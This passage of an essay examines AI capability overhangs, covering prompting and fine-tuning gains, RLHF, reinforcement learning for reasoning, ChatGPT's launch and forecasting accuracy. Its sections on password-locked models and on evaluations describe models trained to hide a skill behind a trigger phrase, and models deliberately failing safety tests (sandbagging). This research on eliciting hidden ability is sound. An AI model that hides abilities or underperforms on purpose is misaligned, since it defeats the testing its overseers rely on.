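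Step-by-step prompting is a simple example. Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same 780 billion tokens. By the 6 × *N* × *D* formula, the smaller model took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations to train and the larger one 2.5 × 10²⁴. On GSM8K and another set of arithmetic problems, step-by-step prompting improved the smaller model more than moving to the larger one did. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about the ratio of the two training runs, or roughly 9. If developers triple their training compute every year (an invented rate), this gain equals two years of growth, though only on these problems.

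Even this estimate is probably too high. PaLM's larger version was trained on too little text for its size, so some of its extra compute was wasted, which makes the benefit of the prompt look larger by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with more recent models, they found smaller gains.

They took their figures from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the improvements they studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The table gives a few of their estimates, with the one-time compute for each improvement shown as a share of the compute used to train the model.

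| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | About 9 on two sets of arithmetic problems | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Training to use a web browser | About 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| A scaffold that plans, tests and revises | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times higher |
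| Fine-tuning on carefully prepared scientific papers | Over 67 on hard mathematics, about 5 on easier tests | 10% | Unchanged |

With the checker, a model with 6 billion weights beats one with 175 billion, but the smaller model has to write 100 answers to each question and the checker has to read them all. Computation rises with the number of weights, so writing and reading those answers takes about seven times as much of it as asking the larger model once (200 × 6 / 175). That would suit someone who badly wants one problem solved, but probably not a company with millions of users.

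The unit becomes misleading when extra training compute hardly helps. If ten times the compute adds only one point to a score, a prompt that adds six points has a gain of 10⁶, or a million, mostly because compute has so little effect on that test. Davidson and colleagues got a figure of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and voting on mathematics problems, and thought some of their such estimates were implausibly high. Researchers also tend to publish results on the tests where their own technique does best. Gains from different techniques probably don't multiply, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes.

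Some of the improvements in the table are also doubtful cases of unused ability. A model trained further on scientific papers, with a tenth as much compute as its original training used, has presumably learned some mathematics from them. An improvement from a prompt alone is much better evidence that the model already had the ability.

Even so, these estimates suggest that existing models had a good deal of unused ability in particular areas, and that people could bring it out cheaply. The compute for the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Far more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model, so people outside the few companies that build such models can also bring out this ability.

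### What raters' preferences show

OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, which Christiano co-authored, bears most directly on his claim about RLHF. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and compare the models' responses. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sample answers and then applied RLHF. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.3% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

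Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion weights. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to help it follow instructions. By the formula that reward models use, these percentages correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points. If raters' choices fit that formula, the better prompt removed roughly half of InstructGPT's advantage without any training.

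People may prefer a model's answers even when the model is no more capable. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), models had to remove offensive words from a sentence. The InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights succeeded 2.5% of the time. With 175 billion weights, InstructGPT succeeded 35.6% of the time and the original GPT-3 38.5%, so InstructGPT's extra training hadn't helped with this task. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 somewhat worse at certain reading and translation tests, though mixing in some of the original training greatly reduced the damage. Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain at over 3,900 when raters judged how well it followed instructions, but found no gain on many standard tests. They called the first figure overly optimistic because RLHF trains a model to do well on that measure.

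Raters were still noticing real improvements. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It could also follow instructions to summarise computer code, which GPT-3 could do only with more careful prompting. But the prompts came mostly from users of earlier versions of InstructGPT, so they were probably the kind of plain request that suited it.

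This is good evidence for the first step of Christiano's argument, that without RLHF people would underestimate AI for longer. But skilled users could already get some of the same results from GPT-3, and the people who decide how much to invest in AI may well have such users as advisers. The comparison also combines the effects of RLHF with those of fine-tuning on sample answers, which a developer could do without RLHF.

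### Hiding a skill on purpose

In all these experiments, nobody knows the model's full ability, so nobody can say what share of it a method has found. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoids this problem by hiding a known skill and then trying to recover it.

The researchers train a model to imitate a strong model's answers when a password appears before and after the problem, and a weak model's answers otherwise. The usual password is "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In the training examples with weak answers, 20% of the problems have no password and the rest have a wrong one. The trained model therefore looks weak to anyone who doesn't know the password, but the researchers know how well it can do.

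Further training on a few good answers, without the password, often recovered the hidden skill. A few examples can't teach a weak model a whole subject, so this result supports using light fine-tuning to look for unused ability in ordinary models.

The researchers hid these skills by fine-tuning, though, so it may not be surprising that more fine-tuning uncovered them. An ability that a model has never connected to any request, like the hat pictures in Park and colleagues' experiment, may be harder to recover. Evaluators also need examples of good answers, and they may not have any for a task that no person can do well.

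### Whether reinforcement learning reveals ability or creates it

From 2024, developers increasingly trained models to reason using a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need human raters. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. Models trained this way did much better on hard problems, and many researchers believed the models were learning new ways to reason.

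Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this belief by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Researchers call the average of this probability over a set of problems pass@*k*. Ordinary test scores are close to pass@1, which can be low even for problems that the model occasionally solves.

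Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B. The table shows the average for the two problems.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

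When each model gets one attempt, the trained model seems more than seven times better than the base model. With 16 attempts, the base model does better because it still solves B occasionally. In this example, training made the model more reliable at one problem it could already solve but left it unable to solve another.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. The researchers concluded that this kind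 of training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has.

With hundreds of attempts, a base model might reach the right answer by luck, especially if the answer is a small whole number. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for success on programming problems, since a random program is very unlikely to pass every test. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's reasoning, which suggests it could have written that reasoning itself, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

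Distillation, which means training a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Training can therefore add abilities as well as reveal them, and comparing pass@*k* scores can distinguish the two.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side, as its title indicates. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually from easier to harder. It might matter because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model succeeds at least once. In their controlled experiments, Yue and colleagues gave the model eight attempts at each problem before each adjustment. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so it almost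 never learns from that problem. Training on easier problems that need the same skill could raise the success rate until the hard one starts to yield rewards. When Yue and colleagues allowed 32 attempts instead of eight, the trained model's results over many attempts improved slightly, although the base model still overtook it.

Scale is another reason for caution. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. They also suggested that models might learn new strategies if they could act in an environment over many turns, as agents do, instead of writing one answer at a time. Their results are weaker evidence about the much larger training runs of the leading companies than about the training methods they tried.

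The distinction between revealing an ability and creating one also becomes less clear as the number of attempts grows. With enough attempts, random typing would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledged this but replied that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. But a user still has to identify which of the 1,024 answers is right. This is easy when the answer is a program that must pass certain tests and very hard when it is legal advice.

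Reliability can also amount to a new ability when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Even if reinforcement learning teaches a model no individual step that the base model couldn't already do, the trained model might finish a job that nobody had seen the base model finish.

The argument about overhangs depends considerably on whether reinforcement learning mainly reveals ability or creates it. If it mainly reveals ability, then base models already had reasoning ability that wasn't being used, and the rapid progress that followed should slow down as developers use up what those models contain. There's no such limit if reinforcement learning creates ability. Yue and colleagues make a good case that much of the early improvement came from revealing existing ability, but their results don't establish that the rest did.

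### Whether the gap is growing

Developers keep finding unused ability in existing models, but they also build new models that may contain more of it. Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open-source models at Conjecture, argued that companies rush to the next model before they understand the current one, leaving more and more ability unused. He contrasted them with an imaginary company that starts its next model only once it is confident that it has got everything out of the last one. Far more research goes into making the best models stronger than into finding out what an old model like GPT-3 can do. Alfour also thought that an hour spent learning to write better prompts still brought large gains, and that in three years people would know much more about how to use the models they already had.

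Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the gap had probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. Companies now use reinforcement learning to draw out abilities that users once had to find themselves, and he expected this to work fairly well on the kinds of task used in training. He thought that using much more computation might match what ordinary models would do 6 to 12 months later, but at a much higher cost. GPT-5, then a leading model, already used a good deal of computation on its highest setting, so he didn't expect enormous gains from using more.

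Greenblatt conceded that models might do worse than they could on messy work with no clear right answer. He suggested setting a rough upper limit on this gap by comparing such work with tasks that models are trained to do. Suppose a model completes 70% of a set of programming jobs but only 30% of a set of office jobs that are no easier. If better methods could at most make it as good at the office jobs as it is at programming, the gap would be no more than 40 points. This is useful, but it assumes that the programming score is close to the model's best, and people have to judge which jobs are equally difficult.

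Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems on a well-known programming test with a very simple scaffold, compared with 74% with a better one. If a better scaffold adds only seven points, the model has little unused ability on that kind of task. Others thought that models made avoidable mistakes when running a small shop or browsing the web because companies had put far less effort into these tasks than into programming, but these tasks may also just be harder for the models.

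Yue and colleagues measured this more systematically, though only for a small model. They compared a trained model's success rate on one attempt with its base model's success rate within 256 attempts. The difference was more than 40 points for all six training methods they tried. This suggests that reinforcement learning had left a lot of ability unused, but using it would take 256 times the computation and a reliable way of recognising the right answer. Greenblatt had this sort of computation-heavy gain in mind. A programmer with good tests for checking answers could benefit from it far more than a lawyer could.

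Alfour and Greenblatt both gave their judgement of models from 2025, and neither had measured how the gap changed over time. A participant in the discussion proposed a good experiment in which people try to make the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago perform as well as today's. Researchers would need to repeat it every year with the same tests, the same computing budget and about the same amount of human effort. If the best available methods added the equivalent of six months of progress to one year's models and twelve months to the next year's, Alfour would be right that the gap was growing.

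Even that comparison would be biased towards showing a shrinking gap, because people have had less time to explore newer models. For example, PaLM's 2022 scores were 12.5% with the question alone and 17.9% with solved examples added. Anyone who tested it before researchers learned to use step-by-step prompting and voting would have found only that small gap. With those methods, it scored up to 74.4%. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* concludes that there isn't enough data to predict such gains well, and calls for experiments on how different methods combine.

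For now, Greenblatt's view seems more likely for mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and have strong reasons to get the most out of their models. Alfour's is more plausible for work that models haven't been trained to do. Both could be right, in which case the average size of the gap would matter less than which kinds of work it appears in.

### Why a failed test proves so little

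In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

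Repeating the same test can't establish that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, its success rate with that prompt and scaffold is very probably below 1%, but a different prompt might still work. Failures with many different methods are better evidence, particularly if skilled people have tried hard for a long time. In Park and colleagues' experiment, every method failed before about 6,000 steps and several worked soon afterwards, which suggests that the ability was missing at first. But this conclusion depends on a judgement about how thorough the search was, which no test score can replace.

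Under-elicitation matters most when a company cites a model's failure on a test as evidence that the model is safe. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best methods available and leaving a margin for better ones. In its 2023 safety tests, for instance, Anthropic counted a model as passing a task if it succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and treated the danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. A margin like this could cover a modest improvement in prompting but may not cover a jump from 5% to 71%.

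How much testers can safely miss also depends on which danger they are testing for. To find out whether criminals could misuse a model, testers only have to draw out its abilities better than the criminals can. They may have advantages, such as permission to fine-tune the model, unless its weights have been published or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart argue that being better than other people isn't enough if the worry is that the model might act against people's wishes by itself, because it may be able to use abilities that no human tester has found.

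Such a model might also fail tests deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy listed as an open question whether fine-tuning on good answers can reliably prevent sandbagging and other kinds of under-elicitation. Results from the password-locked models offer some hope that it can when testers have good answers to train on. But testers can't supply examples of a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so a model that fails to produce one may still be able to.

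## The launch of ChatGPT as a test of the argument

OpenAI had sold access to its language models for two and a half years, but most people had never heard of them when it released ChatGPT as a free web chatbot on 30 November 2022. By some estimates, 100 million people had used it within about two months. No other episode comes as close to what Christiano described, where the public underrates AI for a long time and then notices its mistake almost at once. But the launch was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed the model, the training, the format and the price, some of them in the same week. People still disagree about which change mattered.

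### Thirty months of models

GPT-3 came out in May 2020 as a base model. Programmers could send text to it from their own software, and other customers could try it on a test page called the Playground, where the model continued whatever they typed into a blank box. Over the next two years OpenAI added models that followed instructions better.

| Date | Release | What OpenAI changed | Who could use it |
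|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Scale: 175 billion weights | Approved customers, at first from a waiting list |
| January 2022 | text-davinci-001 | Fine-tuning on sample answers and highly rated outputs | Customers |
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | A newer base model, with similar fine-tuning | Customers |
| Late November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | RLHF | Customers |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | RLHF on conversations, and a simple chat page | Anyone with a free account |
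| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A stronger base model | ChatGPT subscribers, then programmers |

OpenAI had RLHF throughout this period and described InstructGPT in early 2022. But it did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002, although it offered both as InstructGPT models. Even people who studied the two models closely assumed that it had. One forum writer blamed RLHF in a post's title for text-davinci-002 giving much the same answer every time, and later had to change the title. The perception gap therefore formed while OpenAI had the technique but mostly left it out of the models it sold.

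The people who built ChatGPT didn't expect it to be a sensation. They considered chatbots a minor field with no successful precedent, and Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model that had generated false research. Some of them wanted to wait for GPT-4, which OpenAI was already developing. The day before the launch, the company presented ChatGPT to a journalist as a small update to InstructGPT. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, explains in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the team didn't want to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". He was probably right that the technology wasn't one. OpenAI knew roughly what its model could do but underestimated how many people would want it.

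### The response

By some estimates, ChatGPT was the fastest-growing internet service ever, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). The bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than twice as many as in December. In the same month Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and soon began adding OpenAI's technology to its Office programs and its Bing search engine. By then, Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* was calling the chatbot the world's hottest technology.

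Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. That is very little time to develop a large language model from nothing and turn it into a product. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, by early 2022. The companies' plans to release chatbots changed much faster than their ability to build them could have.

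The Microsoft deal is a poor measure of ChatGPT's effect because Microsoft was evidently already interested in investing more before the launch. It had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and in October 2022, a month before the launch, the press reported talks about a further investment. ChatGPT may still have raised the price or hurried the signing.

### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled by Christiano's claim that RLHF hardly affected AI companies' revenue. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to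 RLHF. After seeing the estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users, he raised his figure for ChatGPT's impact by 50%.

Habryka also doubted that someone else would soon have done the same. He said that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 (it was actually two and a half) and that only Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, had set up its own RLHF training. He overlooked DeepMind, which had described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow two months before ChatGPT. Sparrow weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because he wanted to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models, had moved to DeepMind by then.

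Christiano gave a different explanation for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were mainly for programmers, and far more people could use it. It went viral because these people hadn't noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. Another commenter guessed that a free chat page relying on imitation training and clever prompts would have impressed a journalist or investor just as much.

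John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, later gave some support to each side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought an outsider able to fine-tune one of OpenAI's newer models could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but only after several rounds of training in which people edited the model's own answers. He said one round of training on answers written by people wouldn't have been enough, because a model has trouble imitating text that it might never produce itself. He also thought an earlier OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning would have come fairly close if someone had given it a chat interface, though it was worse at sticking to facts and recognising its limits.

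The dispute is partly about how to divide credit. If ChatGPT would have flopped without RLHF, without a chat page or without free access, then removing any one of the three would have lost the whole $10 billion. Adding up the three effects would give $30 billion, three times the actual amount. Christiano complained that Habryka's method would credit AI's many causes with far more investment than actually existed. A commenter replied that this isn't always a mistake, since two founders who couldn't have started a company without each other are each responsible for all of it. The commenter took no position on ChatGPT. For someone deciding whether to avoid RLHF, only the effect of removing RLHF matters, and that effect can be large even if a free chat page was also very important.

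### From dollars to weeks

The argument over the $10 billion ended in near agreement. Christiano had called the figure totally unreasonable, so Habryka explained how he reached it. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, counting what large companies spent internally. It might vary by about 50% from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well products did. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that half to be worth $10 billion. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly, and said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

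He even supplied an argument in Habryka's favour. When many independent causes affect a total, the squares of their typical effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. A hundred such causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of √(100 × 10²) = $100 billion, not $1 trillion. Many $10 billion causes can therefore contribute to a total that typically varies by $100 billion.

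A lasting increase in spending means that spending reaches every later level sooner, by the time it would otherwise have taken to grow that much. If spending grows by a factor of *g* each year, an increase of a fraction *x* brings those levels forward by ln(1 + *x*) / ln *g* years. The table shows the result at two hypothetical growth rates. Its last row comes from another commenter, who thought Habryka's total implied far more AI staff than the large companies could have hired, and guessed that they would invest closer to $50 billion.

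| What $10 billion adds | Spending grows 30% a year | Spending triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of $500 billion | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| 5% of $200 billion | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 20% of $50 billion | 36 weeks | 9 weeks |

Christiano estimated that an increase of 2% to 5% would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. This is close to the result for spending that triples every year. He noted that the answer also depends on diminishing returns and the supply of skilled people, neither of which the formula includes. Overall, he guessed that human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the launch of ChatGPT.

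Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought advanced AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. He thought that each dollar of investment it attracted would speed up progress toward advanced AI three to five times as much as a dollar of ordinary AI investment, because more of the money would go to companies trying to build human-level AI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. Both men were guessing, and neither range is very large compared with the years that most forecasts at the time gave until advanced AI.

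Christiano also thought the gap would have closed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That release came on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If investment grew by 50% a year while people underrated AI and tripled every year once they noticed, those 15 weeks of faster growth would leave investment about 22% higher than if people had noticed only in March. Later milestones would then come nine or ten weeks sooner. If growth rose only from 2.2-fold to threefold a year, they would come about four weeks sooner. Starting the faster growth 15 weeks earlier cannot bring milestones forward by more than 15 weeks, so Habryka's upper estimate of 16 requires some other effect, such as a more reckless race, or the possibility that GPT-4 would not have made people notice.

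However, this calculation assumes a world without the launch of ChatGPT, while Christiano's original argument is about a world without RLHF, which OpenAI also used on GPT-4. If every company had avoided RLHF, GPT-4 would have been less helpful when people first used it, and the gap might have lasted well beyond March. How much longer it lasted would have depended on how well the substitutes for RLHF worked.

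### Two OpenAI models and a search engine

The main evidence on the substitutes is still Christiano's comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the older model without RLHF, fine-tuning it on sample answers and on outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. A user who tried both models on trivia questions found the newer one slightly better. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in several small Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine from a person. This user tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and thought it was clearly better at conversation, but said they might have prompted the older model badly. A third user thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

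These are mostly impressions, and OpenAI warned that it might have trained models of the same type on different data. A more serious weakness is that people's ratings helped shape both models. The comparison therefore shows roughly what developers would lose if they gave up reinforcement learning but kept training on the answers that raters liked best. Developers who gave up human ratings altogether couldn't have made text-davinci-002 either. They would have had to rely on examples written by people, and Schulman thought that one round of those would not produce something like ChatGPT. Christiano's comparison supports him better if "avoiding RLHF" means giving up only the reinforcement learning, but that would also slow developers down less than giving up ratings altogether.

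Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot. If Gwern was right that Sydney was trained without RLHF, then Microsoft had used a huge budget and the best available substitute for RLHF and still produced what Habryka called an economically unviable product. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. He also offered to bet that with only more supervised training (training on examples of good answers), the chatbot would still make far worse mistakes than ChatGPT.

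Sydney is a good example of why averages can mislead. If one chatbot gave an appalling reply once in 1,000 conversations and another once in 100,000, a test with a few hundred questions would probably find no difference between them. But with 13 million conversations a day, the first would give 13,000 appalling replies and the second 130. Another commenter thought it plausible that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent bad ones.

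But nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, so it had a stronger base model than ChatGPT did at its launch. It also searched the web, and users deliberately put text online for it to find and react to. One commenter blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, even though they had not gone through RLHF either. Microsoft first limited the length of conversations, which requires no training, and this kept the product running.

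A commenter suggested Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, as a chatbot that had impressed people with fine-tuning and prompts alone. But its developers might have used RLHF on the underlying model, so it is no better as evidence than Sydney. A useful test would be to train one copy of a base model with RLHF and another with the best substitute, then offer both to large numbers of people on the same web page. OpenAI could have run this test in 2022, but in all the public comparisons the chatbots differ in more than the training method.

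### Whether the gap slowed anyone down

Christiano's explanation of ChatGPT's success is a problem for his argument about overhangs. If a free chat page revealed what language models could do, a company could have closed the gap without RLHF, and avoiding RLHF would not have kept it open for long. If Habryka is right, RLHF did help to close the gap, as the first step of Christiano's argument requires, but it also brought in the money that Christiano's critics were worried about. ChatGPT is better evidence that people can underrate AI for years and then quickly change their minds than that avoiding RLHF makes them do so.

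The next step, that underrating AI slows progress, doesn't fit the period very well. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google announced PaLM, which took about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3. So the largest published training run had grown roughly threefold a year while most of the public paid no attention. OpenAI was developing GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. Schulman told Patel that he had moved his team to language models after GPT-3, so the success that changed his plans came in 2020. Christiano himself mentioned start-ups raising money at billion-dollar valuations and language-model applications earning hundreds of millions.

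Progress might still have been faster if more people had understood GPT-3. Jones had expected much larger projects within months, but Google took almost two years to announce a project only eight times as large. More investors might have funded such projects, and Google might have released a chatbot in 2021. But the companies that trained the largest models had already made up their minds, and their beliefs affected the pace of research much more than the beliefs of the millions who later tried ChatGPT. The public's underestimate of GPT-3 seems to have delayed products and competition more than better models.

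The launch may have affected more than funding. Habryka worried most about the number of companies in the race. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the laboratories that had led the field, and he thought competition between them would make regulation harder. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that are costly for smaller competitors, and that a sudden wave of impressive AI might make the public more willing to regulate it. Christiano thought bringing such a wake-up forward by a week might even be good. If he is right, the harm was smaller than the number of weeks lost from the timeline suggests, because people made better use of the time that remained.

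### Spending before and after

Catch-up growth should show up in spending, but the $10 billion effect Habryka and Christiano discussed would be too small to notice. It is 2% to 5% of Habryka's total, which he thought could vary by about 50% from one year to the next. Only a much larger response would stand out, and it might take a while to appear because companies need time to order chips and put up buildings.

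The capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft is a rough guide to investment in data centres, since these companies build most of the large American ones. According to their accounts, it rose from about $70 billion in 2019 to $150 billion in 2022, or 29% a year. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, it stayed at about $150 billion; at the earlier growth rate, it would have reached about $195 billion. In 2024 it rose to roughly $230 billion, still a little below the earlier trend.

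Amazon's warehouses distort these totals, because the company built many during the pandemic and then cut back. The other three companies spent about $54 billion in 2019, $88 billion in 2022, $95 billion in 2023 and $145 billion in 2024. Their spending grew 18% a year before ChatGPT and only about 8% in the year after it, then jumped to about a fifth above the earlier trend in 2024. Spending rose steeply again in 2025 and passed that trend whether or not Amazon is included. Construction took more than a year to accelerate after ChatGPT's launch, although the public changed its mind in about two months.

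Christiano's argument predicts the faster spending seen after 2023, but other explanations also fit. GPT-4 and its successors were better products, so companies may have spent more because they had more to sell. The earlier trend is also a questionable baseline, because it comes from years when investors supposedly underrated AI. If they did, spending was too low in 2022, and exceeding the old trend could simply mean returning to the growth rate AI would have had all along. Catch-up growth would have to be faster than the growth that would have occurred if everyone had understood GPT-3 in 2020, and there is no data on that scenario.

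## Forecasts and surveys of what AI can do

Christiano's argument begins with people underestimating AI, which can mean underestimating existing systems or future ones. Only a mistake about existing systems is a perception gap. For example, somebody who says in 2026 that no AI system can write a working computer program has a perception gap, which a demonstration can correct in an afternoon. Somebody who says that no AI system will run a factory before 2045 may also be wrong, but that is a forecast about systems nobody has built yet, and it may go uncorrected for years.

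The two errors often go together, because people tend to base forecasts on what they think AI can do now. But a researcher can know exactly what the best model scores on a test and still underestimate how fast the score will rise. Investors also need forecasts, since a data centre that a company starts building now will run models that come out in two or three years. Low forecasts could therefore slow AI progress even if everybody judged existing systems correctly. But there would then be no hidden ability to discover all at once, so the sudden correction Christiano describes would need some other trigger.

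### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on several tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems, and the forecasters' median prediction for the end of June 2022 was about 13%. A Google model reached about 50% that month, a level the forecasters hadn't expected until 2025.

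The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

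The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given a probability of 21.4% to the result that models achieved on MATH, and the superforecasters had given 9.3%. The probabilities were 25% and 7.2% for the result on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and 43.5% and 20.1% for the result on QuALITY, which asks questions about long texts.

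An event with a 21% chance should happen about one time in five, so no single figure here proves the forecasters wrong. If the three results were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 2% chance of all three happening, and the superforecasters' about 0.1%. But a better language model tends to raise all three scores, so the forecasters may have made one mistake about language models rather than three separate ones.

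The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score any model would get on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

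A reader pointed out under the post that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and one that solves 20% would do so about 16% of the time. Luck is also more likely to affect the result when developers test many models and only the best score counts. The experts were asked to forecast the best score, so they should have allowed for this, and their forecast was still too low. But the jump from 14% to 33% probably exaggerates how far they misjudged the models' progress.

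The forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Since the current scores were public, an expert could know them exactly and still predict 14%. The result is therefore good evidence that the forecast was bad, but little evidence about whether there was a perception gap.

### Forecasts that were right or too high

People who already expected fast progress made better forecasts. At the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 replied. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped compare their median forecasts with what happened. The figures in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose results the organisers added some weeks after the survey opened.

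| What they forecast | Starting figure | Forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
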